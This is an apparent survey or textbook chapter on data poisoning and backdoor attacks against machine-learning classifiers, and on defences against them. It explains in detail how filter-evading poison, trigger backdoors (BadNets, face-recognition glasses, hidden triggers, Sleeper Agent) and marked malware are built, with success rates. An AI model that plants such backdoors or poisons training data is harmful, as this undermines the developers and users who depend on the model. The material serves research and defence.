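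Ten examples at +9 would stand out in the small classifier's data, where nearly everything lies between −2.5 and +2.5. If the developer discards every A-labelled example more than 2 from the true centre of class A, which is −1, the attacker's best choice is to place all ten at +1. Each example that passes the filter lies at most 2 from the centre, so ten of them can shift the class average by at most 20/110. Ten examples at +1 move the boundary only to 0.09 and raise the error from 2.3% to 2.5%. The filter limits the harm even though all ten poisoned examples remain in the training set.

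Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended this reasoning to classifiers trained on real data. Let $F$ be the set of examples that the filter accepts, $D$ the clean data, and $\rho$ the number of poisoned examples for each clean one. If the model has not overfitted, its test loss is close to its average loss on $D$. Adding the poisoned examples' losses can only make the total larger, because no loss is negative. The developer chooses the parameters that minimise this total, so the worst the attacker can do is the left-hand side of

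$$\max_{P\subseteq F}\ \min_{w}\ \bigl[L(D,w)+\rho\,L(P,w)\bigr]\ \le\ \min_{w}\ \Bigl[L(D,w)+\rho\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(y,x,w)\Bigr]$$

The right-hand side is much easier to compute, because for each $w$ it involves only the worst example the filter would accept. The argument also assumes that the filter keeps the clean examples that matter.

The algorithm for computing the bound repeatedly finds the example with the highest loss under the current model that the filter would accept, then adjusts the model to allow for it. The examples it collects make up an attack. For convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, the damage from this attack approaches the bound on large data sets. Before deploying a filter, a developer who has clean data can therefore estimate how much damage an attack could do. The method does not work for deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

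Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The bounds were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The classifier represented each review by its words, from a vocabulary of 89,527. Most of these words have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker can vary them widely without leaving the region the filter accepts.

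A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. In the small classifier, 30 A-labelled examples could then sit at +1.6 instead of +1, because they would drag the estimated centre towards themselves. The boundary would move to 0.30, compared with 0.23 if the filter knew the true centre. The difference was far greater for the 1s and 7s, where Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error to 40% with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The filter measured distances along the line between the estimated class centres. Their poison changed the direction of that line, so the filter accepted points far outside the original region. With five poisoned examples per 100 or fewer, their bound still showed the classifier was safe.

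### How attackers defeated common filters

The poison in that work targeted one pair of filtering rules. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the attacker had to get past five kinds of filter without knowing which one the developer would use. Two measured distance from the class centres. The other three measured how well a preliminary model fitted each example, how far the example lay from its neighbours, and how far it lay from a flat surface fitted to the data, much as in ANTIDOTE. A developer might discard the most suspicious 5% of each class.

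Koh and colleagues modified earlier attacks by adding the filters' rules to the poisoner's optimisation problem as constraints and by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each looked less unusual. The existing attacks they tested did not account for the filters, and all of them failed against the filters. The table gives the results for linear support vector machines.

| Task | Filter | Poisoned per 100 clean | Error before | Error after | Source |
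|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s | True centres | 30 | 1% | At most 4% | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| 1s and 7s | Estimated centres | 30 | 1% | 40% | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| Dogs and fish | Estimated centres | 30 | 1% | 22% | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| Film reviews | True centres | 3 | 12% | 23% | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| Dogs and fish | Five common filters | 3 | 1% | 8% | Koh and colleagues |
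| Spam (Enron emails) | Five common filters | 3 | 3% | 24% | Koh and colleagues |
| Film reviews | Five common filters | 3 | 12% | 29% | Koh and colleagues |

The same attacks barely affected the classifier for 1s and 7s at three poisoned examples per 100, as the earlier bound had predicted. The attacker also had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The filters were automatic, and a person reading the emails might have noticed that some of the poisoned ones were nonsense.

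Even so, the results made a filter's success against earlier attacks a weak reason to trust it. Koh and colleagues argued that anomaly detectors work well on errors that arise independently, whereas a poisoner can coordinate all the poisoned examples. Two other defences also looked doubtful. Discarding examples that the trained model fits badly may miss poison designed to be fitted well. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters to limit any one example's influence, can help the attacker, because a less flexible model has to shift its boundary to accommodate the poison.

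Outlier removal still helped. Without the limit on distance from the class centre, an attacker could change the model as much as they liked. Measuring distance along the line between the centres reduced the final error by a few more percentage points. The filters based on neighbours and on the flat surface added almost nothing.

On the text data, a wide gap remained between the damage from the best known attack and the upper bound, so the damage from the worst possible attack was unknown. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) closed this gap for very small models in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They wrote the choice of poison, every step of training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Solving it exactly finds the most harmful allowed attack and proves that no other is worse. The result applies to one starting point and one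 order of the training data, and these problems take so much computation that exact answers have so far been limited to small linear models.

### Why deep networks lose little to a few poisoned examples

Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried their method on a convolutional network, then the usual kind for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. They added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The network's error rose slightly, but the rise was not significant. In the same set-up, ten images computed for a logistic regression model raised its error from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers presented the test as preliminary, and it used a low poison rate of under 1%, but the result suggested that deep networks were harder to damage.

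One of the attacks by Koh and colleagues helps to explain why. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters $\tilde w$ that do badly on test data but reasonably well on the clean training data. The attacker then looks for poison that would make training settle there, which requires the gradients of the poisoned and clean data to cancel:

$$\nabla_w L(D,\tilde w)+\rho\,\nabla_w L(P,\tilde w)=0$$

The small classifier works the same way. When ten poisoned examples at +9 have moved the average of class A to −0.09, each of the 100 clean examples pulls it back by 0.91 on average, and each poisoned one pulls it forward by 9.09. A single poisoned example would have to pull by 91 to hold the average there. In general, with one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, the poison's average gradient must be 100 times as large as the clean data's to balance it.

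Cancelling gradients worked well for linear models. It did slightly more damage than the influence-function attack on the spam data. It also avoids slow calculations with second derivatives, so Koh and colleagues could use it on the much larger set of film reviews.

Deep networks are harder to poison this way. If the training set is large, parameters that do badly on test inputs usually do badly on the clean training data too, so the poisoned images must cancel a large gradient, and the limits on pixel values restrict how much each image can contribute. A flexible network can also fit a few odd examples without changing its predictions elsewhere, which is the reverse of the problem with strong regularisation. Even if the gradient at $\tilde w$ is zero, training may end elsewhere because the loss has many other low points. These arguments are based on how training works, and a cleverer attack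 might get around them.

Attackers who control only a small part of a deep network's training data therefore do better with narrower aims, such as planting a backdoor, lowering robust accuracy without changing clean accuracy, or getting a language model to repeat false medical claims.

### Perturbing nearly every example

Deep networks are much easier to damage when someone can alter most or all of the training set. The person doing this is often not an attacker in the ordinary sense, but the owner of some images who wants to publish them without letting others train on them. The owner adds a perturbation to each image that is too small to notice and leaves the label correct. Researchers call the results unlearnable examples. One common method chooses the perturbations $\delta_i$ to make the training loss as small as possible:

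$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(y_i,x_i+\delta_i,w)$$

This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The perturbations become an easy clue to the label, and a network that can rely on it learns little about what the images show. Ordinary test images do not contain the clue, so accuracy on them can fall towards chance, which is 10% with ten classes.

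Adversarial perturbations can also serve as poison. The owner perturbs each picture of a dog until an existing model classifies it as, say, a cat, then publishes it with the label "dog". A network trained on such pictures learns to associate cat-like features with dogs and misclassifies unaltered images. With either method, the owner needs to alter nearly everything the victim will train on, because the network could otherwise learn to recognize the same kinds of things from unaltered pictures.

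#### The reply from adversarial training

Adversarial training undoes much of this damage. Suppose that the owner has moved each clean image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, to $\tilde x$, and that the developer trains on the worst perturbation of up to $\varepsilon$ around $\tilde x$. The clean image is itself one of the possibilities, so

$$\ell(y,x,w)\ \le\ \max_{\|x'-\tilde x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(y,x',w)$$

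Reducing the right-hand side lets the developer limit the loss on the clean images without seeing them. The owner can respond by choosing perturbations that keep the right-hand side high even after adversarial training. The inequality still holds then, but the right-hand side is only a weak limit on the clean loss.

One such method from 2022, robust error-minimisation, works only when the perturbations used in adversarial training are less than half as large as the owner's, according to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), which reports the same limit for a later variant. If the owner changes each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, for example, a developer who trains against changes of more than 4 steps recovers much of the data's value. Judging by that result, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) overstates the method's success when it describes robust error-minimisation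 as having defeated adversarial training.

The same paper introduces MI-UE, a method that remains more effective under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it limited a network's accuracy to 45.55% at one tested strength of adversarial training. It also produced the lowest accuracy under most of the other defences tested. This is strong protection for the data's owner, although 45.55% is still well above chance.

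*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a smaller effect. After adversarial training on its unlearnable examples, a model reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below a model trained normally on the original data. The paper describes the resulting model as largely unusable. But adversarial training tends to lower accuracy even on clean data, so the perturbations may account for only part of the gap, and a data thief might still find 74.5% accuracy good enough.

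#### Removing the perturbations first

A developer can also clean the images before training. Compression discards fine detail, often including the perturbation. Purification uses a generative model, typically a diffusion model, to redraw each image without the perturbation. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports that leading compression and purification methods defeat existing unlearnable examples made in what it calls a single domain, and proposes a more robust design.

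*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) finds that simple preprocessing defences take little computation but are unreliable, because more complex perturbations often survive them. Generative purification restores the data well but needs elaborate models and extra data, which makes it hard to apply to very large collections. The developer's main obstacle is expense. The developer also has more time than the owner, who cannot change the perturbations once the images are public, while anyone holding a copy can wait for a better way to remove them.

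Owners also can't be sure how well unlearnable examples work when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained model. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* notes that researchers have mostly designed them for networks trained from scratch and have hardly explored this case. A pretrained model can already recognise a great deal in a picture, so it may depend less on a planted clue.

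## 2017 to 2021: triggers planted through training data

Deep networks are flexible, which makes them hard to damage with a few poisoned examples. The same flexibility helps an attacker plant a backdoor, because the network can learn an extra rule and stay accurate on everything else.

The small classifier can learn such a rule once its inputs have a second feature. Suppose that this feature is 0 in all clean data, like a corner of a photograph that is always black. The attacker takes ten examples that look like class B, at +1 on the first feature, sets the second feature to 5, and labels them A. The average of class A moves from (−1, 0) to (−0.82, 0.45), while the average of class B stays at (1, 0). An input whose second feature is $t$ now counts as A if its first feature satisfies

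$$x_1<0.034+0.25\,t$$

Clean inputs have $t=0$, so their boundary has hardly moved and the test error is still 2.3%. When the attacker sets $t$ to 5, the boundary moves to 1.28, and the classifier mislabels 71.5% of triggered B inputs as A. The attacker can use a different value after deployment. With $t=10$, the boundary is at 2.53 and the attack success rate is 99.9%.

### A sticker on a stop sign

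In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what a dishonest contractor could do when training a network for a customer. The customer specifies the architecture, so the contractor can't use the ideal attack, which is to attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. A single ordinary network has to both perform the customer's task and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained such a network by adding copies of some images to the training data, with the trigger inserted and the wrong labels attached.

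BadNets first tested its attack on the MNIST digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in ordinary images. In one version, the network was trained to label every triggered digit as the next one up. It did so more than 99% of the time, and its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. The attack worked at a poison rate of 10%, and higher rates raised the error on clean images. Some of the network's first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger.

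The next test used 8,612 images of American road signs, which the networks sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Each of three poisoned networks had a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The networks misclassified stop signs as speed limits in 90.3% of cases with a yellow square, 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a picture of a flower. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the unpoisoned network, and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the square, bomb and flower networks. The bomb network might have aroused suspicion, because its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the unpoisoned network.

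Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This showed that an attacker could use the trigger on a physical object, but one photograph is not enough to tell how often it would work from a moving car or in poor light.

The researchers then retrained the last layers of the poisoned network to recognise Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded it might. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A network without the backdoor classified 70.2% of the triggered signs correctly, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. To make accuracy on triggered signs drop by more than 25%, the researchers had to multiply the weights of the neurons that detected the trigger. This requires access to the network's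 weights, which a contractor would have but someone who only supplies data would not.

The attack works at poison rates far below 10%. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) repeated the attack on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and found it very successful with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15%.

### Glasses that fool a face-recognition system

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker with much less power than a contractor. The attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and can only slip in a few labelled photographs, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attacker wants to be recognised as someone else, such as an employee who may enter a locked room.

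Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. They pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 photographs of various faces and labelled every photograph as the person to be impersonated. The trained model identified about 90% of faces with those sunglasses as that person, and other glasses never had this effect. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on clean data.

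The poison rate of about 0.01% makes the attack seem smaller than it was, because all 57 poisoned images carried one person's label. The dataset had only about 470 images per person on average, so the poison would make up about a tenth of a typical person's images. Someone who looked through them would see many different faces in the same sunglasses.

An attacker can make the poison harder to notice by blending the trigger into each picture. If $x$ is the photograph and $k$ the trigger pattern, the poisoned image is

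$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

where a small $\alpha$ gives a faint trigger. The attacker can use a faint trigger in training and a strong one later. In one test, the model trained on 115 images with a pattern of random noise blended in at $\alpha=0.2$. The attack success rate was 54% at the same strength and 97% at $\alpha=0.5$. In the small classifier, raising $t$ from 5 to 10 has the same effect.

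The choice of pattern also mattered. When Chen and colleagues blended the sunglasses into 57 poisoned images at $\alpha=0.2$, the attack still worked, but with a large pair of black-framed glasses it succeeded only 7% of the time. The sunglasses cover more of the face, which may make them easier to learn. With 577 poisoned images, every pair they tried succeeded more than 90% of the time.

For a physical test, the researchers photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses, each from five angles. They tested each person on a model trained without images of that person. The attack needed both real photographs and digitally edited images, so the training data included 20 photographs of the other four people wearing the glasses, along with edited images. With 40 poisoned images in total, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people, but even 200 were not enough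 to reach 100% for the other three. With 80 poisoned images, the reading glasses worked in at least one of the five photographs of each person. That might be enough for an intruder who can try several poses, but it is much less reliable than the digital attack.

### Why training finds the trigger

In all these attacks the poisoned images have wrong labels. A picture of a frog with a trigger in the corner might be labeled "bird", though everything in the picture except the trigger fits a different label. The loss on such images stays high until the network uses the trigger, which always comes with the label "bird" and is much simpler than the shape of a bird. Tsipras and colleagues point out that training gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong. A few dozen such images can therefore have a large effect.

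The wrong labels also make the attack detectable. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and looked at the 300 with the highest loss. About 20 of those were poisoned, and a person could see that their labels were wrong.

Putting the trigger only on real birds is the obvious remedy, but the network can then recognise the birds without it. When Tsipras and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, and the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The small classifier still learns the trigger because it averages every feature, whether or not the feature is useful. Ten correctly labelled A examples with the second feature set to 5 would still make it classify 57% of triggered B inputs as A.

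### Correct labels on difficult pictures

Tsipras and colleagues solved the problem by adding an adversarial perturbation to each poisoned bird image before adding the trigger. They computed the perturbation to make a separate network misclassify the image. People could still recognise the bird, but the victim's network had difficulty doing so, which made it more likely to learn the trigger.

With 75 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.15%, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not visibly change. To check the explanation, the researchers tracked the network's loss on the poisoned images during training. The loss was as low as on clean images or lower when the trigger was present, but stayed high to the end when it was absent. The network had therefore learned to recognise these birds only by the trigger.

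Adding a little random noise to the poisoned training images helped the attack, but adding a lot made it fail. When an image shows almost nothing, a weak link between the trigger and the label is enough for the network to classify it, but that link is too weak to override a clear picture of a frog at inference. An adversarial perturbation instead adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger even when other evidence contradicts it.

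The first version of the attack used a conspicuous trigger, a black-and-white pattern in one corner of the image, and it stopped working when the developer randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as many do. Tsipras and colleagues therefore put a fainter pattern in all four corners. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength pattern at inference raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

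### Feature collisions and hidden triggers

All of these attackers have to alter an input after deployment, which they sometimes can't do. For example, guards at a staffed entrance may not let a visitor wear odd glasses, and a shop that wants a rival's email marked as spam can't edit that email. In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) addressed such cases with a clean-label targeted poisoning attack that uses no trigger.

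Suppose the attacker wants a network to mistake a certain fish for a dog. Let $f(x)$ be the network's internal description of an image just before the last layer. The attacker starts from a picture of a dog, $b$, and looks for an image close to it that the network describes almost as it describes the fish, $x_t$:

$$\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2$$

The second term keeps the result looking like a dog, so a careful person labels it "dog". If the victim retrains only the last layer, $f$ does not change. Training has to move the boundary to put the poisoned dog on the correct side, and the fish next to it usually ends up on that side too.

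Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retrained its last layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image, a poison rate of under 0.06%. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. However, the conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit any poisoned image exactly.

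When the victim retrained every layer, one poisoned image was not enough. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned image's representation resembled those of other images in its labelled class, while the target's representation stayed where it was. The researchers then used about 50 poisoned images made from different originals and overlaid the target on each at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, this caused the network to classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. The network still started from pretrained weights.

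Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used the same idea to plant a trigger that never appears in the training data. Each poisoned image looked like an ordinary member of the target category, but the model's internal representation of it was close to that of a picture from another category with a small patch pasted on. While computing the poisoned images, they kept changing the patched picture and the position of the patch so that the trigger would work on new images and in any position.

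The training set contained 800 clean images from each of two categories, plus 100 poisoned images in the target category, for a poison rate of 5.9%. The classifier's accuracy on patched images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while its accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. The same number of poisoned images made with the method from *BadNets*, which uses a visible trigger and wrong labels, lowered accuracy on patched images to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

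That comparison involved only two categories, and the victim retrained only the last layer. With 1,000 categories, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63% of the time with 1,000. The attack also weakened when the victim retrained more layers, as Saha and colleagues had expected, because the poison depends on internal descriptions that retraining changes.

### Networks trained from scratch

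Feature collisions are of little use against a network trained from random weights, because it has no stable internal representation to attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained this way. Its method simulated a few steps of the victim's training while computing the poison. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues calculated in *Witches' Brew* (2020) that this required as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, not counting possible savings.

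Their own method, gradient matching, needs one pretrained network and about as much computation as a single pass. Let $x_t$ be the chosen target and $y'$ the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. If the attacker could put the pair $(x_t,y')$ in the training set, the victim would learn it directly. Since the label would look wrong, the attacker instead perturbs correctly labelled images so that they push the network's parameters in the same direction. With $\delta_i$ as the perturbation of image $i$, the attacker solves

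$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\Bigl(\nabla_w\,\ell(y',x_t,w),\ \sum_{i}\nabla_w\,\ell(y_i,x_i+\delta_i,w)\Bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. Suppose the victim takes a small gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned images, whose gradient is $g_P$. If $g_t$ is the gradient for the target with its wrong label, the loss on that pair changes by about $-\eta\,g_t\cdot g_P$. When the cosine is positive, this loss falls, so training on the poisoned images also teaches the network the wrong label for the target.

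The attacker computes the gradients on one trained network and relies on the match also holding on the victim's network. To make this more likely, Geiping and colleagues randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the poisoned images during the search, as a developer might do in training. They also ran the search from several starting points and kept the best result.

Altering 0.1% of ImageNet's images, with no pixel changed by more than 8 steps out of 255, made a standard network trained from scratch misclassify the target image. This is easier than poisoning meant to raise a model's error rate, where the poison has to outweigh the clean data's gradient. Most clean images probably have little effect on how the network classifies one particular picture, so they counteract the poison less.

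The attack by Geiping and colleagues used no trigger and worked only on inputs chosen beforehand. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) combined gradient matching with a hidden trigger, and reported that the method of Saha and colleagues failed on networks trained from scratch. The *Sleeper Agent* attack selects which images to poison and retrains the attacker's copy of the model as the poison develops, to keep the gradients up to date. It worked on ImageNet, and also when the attacker did not know the victim's model.

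### Marked malware

Malware writers can use a trigger to evade detection. They do most of the work in advance and can then add the same trigger, a mark the classifier has learned to recognize, to many files. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied how this could work against security companies that train on publicly submitted files. The attacker adds the mark to harmless files and submits them, and antivirus programs correctly label them "harmless". The classifier learns to treat the mark as a sign of a harmless file, and the attacker later adds it to malware.

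Severi and colleagues used a combination of feature values, such as entries in a file's header, as the trigger. They chose these values using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a model's decision towards "malicious" or "harmless". One kind of trigger sets influential features to values that are rare or weak evidence either way, so that the poisoned files can easily sway the classifier. A second kind copies a combination already common in harmless files, which makes the poisoned files harder to spot.

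They trained their Windows classifiers on 600,000 files, each described by 2,351 features. One used decision trees and the other was a neural network. The table gives the share of marked malware that the classifiers still detected after poisoning, counting only files that a clean classifier had detected.

| File type | Classifier | Features available for the mark | Poison rate | Marked malware recognised |
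|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Decision trees | Any (8 used) | 1% | Under 3% |
| Windows | Neural network | Any (32 used) | 1% | 5% |
| Windows | Decision trees | 17 editable | 1% | 56% |
| Windows | Neural network | 17 editable | 1% | 41% |
| Windows | Decision trees, common combination | 17 editable | 1% | 83% |
| PDF | Random forest | 30 editable | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android | Linear support vector machine | 30, additions only | 2% | 43% |

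The first two rows describe an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. A real attacker has to change the file itself without breaking it, and Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could edit reliably in Windows programs. Judging by the table, this restriction seems to have made the attack substantially less effective, though they describe the loss as slight. The table's figures for the 17 features come from their tests of defences. The attacker could make up for the loss with more poison. At a poison rate of 2%, the restricted attack on the decision trees was about as effective as the unrestricted one at 1%.

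The attacker also had to choose between strength and concealment. An anomaly filter that used only the most important features removed all 6,000 poisoned files with the stronger mark from the decision trees' training data. It found only 204 of those with the common combination, but that mark let just 17% of the malware through. Malware authors only need a mark that protects their own files, and *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) later proposed a selective backdoor for malware classifiers.

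Malware must also still work after the mark is added. Severi and colleagues tried to mark 100 harmless and 100 malicious Windows files for each classifier, then ran the results in a closed test environment. They could not mark some files because these were already larger than the file size the mark required. Of the marked files, all the harmless ones kept their labels, but only 61% to 66% of the malware was still malicious. The researchers estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of harmless files and 47% of malware. Someone who writes new malware to carry the mark might do better.

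The attack would be harder in practice because the attacker also has to know which features the company's classifier uses and supply enough files. In these experiments, 1% of the training set was 6,000 files, but Severi and colleagues note that security companies train on tens to hundreds of millions. The same poison rate would then require at least 100,000 marked files.

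## 2018 to 2026: finding and removing backdoors

A developer who collects the data and trains the model can look for a backdoor in the training data, during training, in the finished model, or in the inputs that arrive after deployment. A developer who downloads a finished model can examine only the model and its inputs. Nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *SoK* concern the finished model, by which point the attack has already succeeded.

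Every defence relies on some clue that separates a backdoor from ordinary learning, so attackers usually defeat it by designing a backdoor that doesn't leave that clue.

### Before the final training: outliers among the features

Poisoned images are hard to detect from their pixels, because a small trigger changes an image much less than images of the same class differ from one another. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for them using features, a trained network's internal description of each image. A network that has learned a backdoor is likely to amplify the trigger in its features, because the trigger determines the label.

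Their method begins by training a network on the untrusted data. For each label, it collects the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ of all the examples with that label and subtracts their average $\bar R$. It then finds the direction $v$ in which these vectors vary most, called the top singular vector, and gives each example the score

$$\tau_i=\bigl((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The developer discards the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The number discarded is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples expected.

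The small classifier shows why this can work. Of its 110 examples labelled A, ten are poisoned and lie at (1, 5). The 110 examples vary most along the direction (0.40, 0.91), which points mostly along the trigger's feature. Each poisoned example scores about 24, and a typical clean one scores about 0.2. Even a clean example three standard deviations from the centre of the clean examples scores no more than about 1.2, so discarding the 15 highest-scoring examples removes all ten poisoned ones.

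The method assumes that clean and poisoned examples are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Let $\sigma^2$ be the most that either group varies in any direction, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, and $q$ the poisoned share of the class, which must be less than half. Tran and colleagues proved that a cut-off exists which misplaces less than a share $q$ of each group if

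$$\|\mu_c-\mu_p\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}$$

For this guarantee to apply, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart when 10% of a class is poisoned, and at least 24.5σ apart when 1% is. The method may still work at smaller distances.

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In their main results, the filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst case it left 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one more varied class.

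The filter fails when the poisoned examples have features much like those of the category they join. Saha and colleagues tested it on their hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned images have correct labels and show no trigger. They set the filter to flag 135 images in the target category, which contained 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of categories it found none of the poisoned images, fewer than the 15 or so that a random choice of 135 would have caught. For one pair it found almost half.

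Researchers still adapt the method to other kinds of data. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code. Attackers could backdoor these models with a 100% success rate by poisoning 1% of the data.

#### Sorting each class into two groups

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a real sign as a speed-limit sign because it detects the features of one, but gives a poisoned stop sign that label because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger.

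Activation clustering also starts by training a network on the untrusted data. It records the last hidden layer's output for every training example, separates the results by label, compresses them to ten dimensions, and divides each class into two groups of similar examples. The grouping algorithm always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poison. The groups' relative sizes are a quick guide, since clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The most reliable test was to train another network without the suspect group and see how it classified those examples. If they are stop signs labelled as speed limits, the new network will usually classify them as stop signs.

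On MNIST digits with 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for grouping the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. The researchers could repair the digit network by correcting the poisoned labels and training for another 14 passes through those examples. Retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

These attacks were easy to catch. On the traffic signs, the model did not learn the backdoor until poison made up more than 10% of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean images do not separate well in feature space. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues later found that activation clustering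 reduced the success rate of a single-pixel attack only from 67% to 55%, while spectral signatures reduced it to 1%. The poisoned images evidently differed enough from clean ones to be found, but not in a way that activation clustering picked up.

### During training: examples learned too quickly

A network usually learns a simple trigger sooner than the rest of its task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data poisoned by nine attacks and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

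Simply discarding the images with the lowest loss would not be enough. Some poisoned images are learned slowly, and those left in the data may still be enough for a backdoor. If the developer waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. The method therefore uses two stages. In the first, it replaces each example's loss $\ell$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Training lowers an example's loss as usual until it falls below 0.5, and then pushes it up again. Clean examples stay near the threshold, but the poisoned ones drop so quickly that they tend to break through it. After 20 of 100 passes, the method puts the 1% of examples with the lowest loss into a suspect set $S$.

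By then the network has already learned the backdoor. In the second stage, training continues on the remaining data $D'$ but works against the suspect set:

$$\min_w\ L(D',w)-L(S,w)$$

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the labels of the suspect examples. The method does not need to find every poisoned example, because they share a trigger and a label, and breaking the link between the two in some examples weakens it in the others. Even with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, isolating 1% of the data cut the success rate of the *BadNets* attack from 100% to 5%. Three other attacks still succeeded between 16% and 27% of the time against the same defense.

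At the more usual poison rate of 10%, the method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on clean data, so Li and colleagues are a little generous in calling the two nearly the same.

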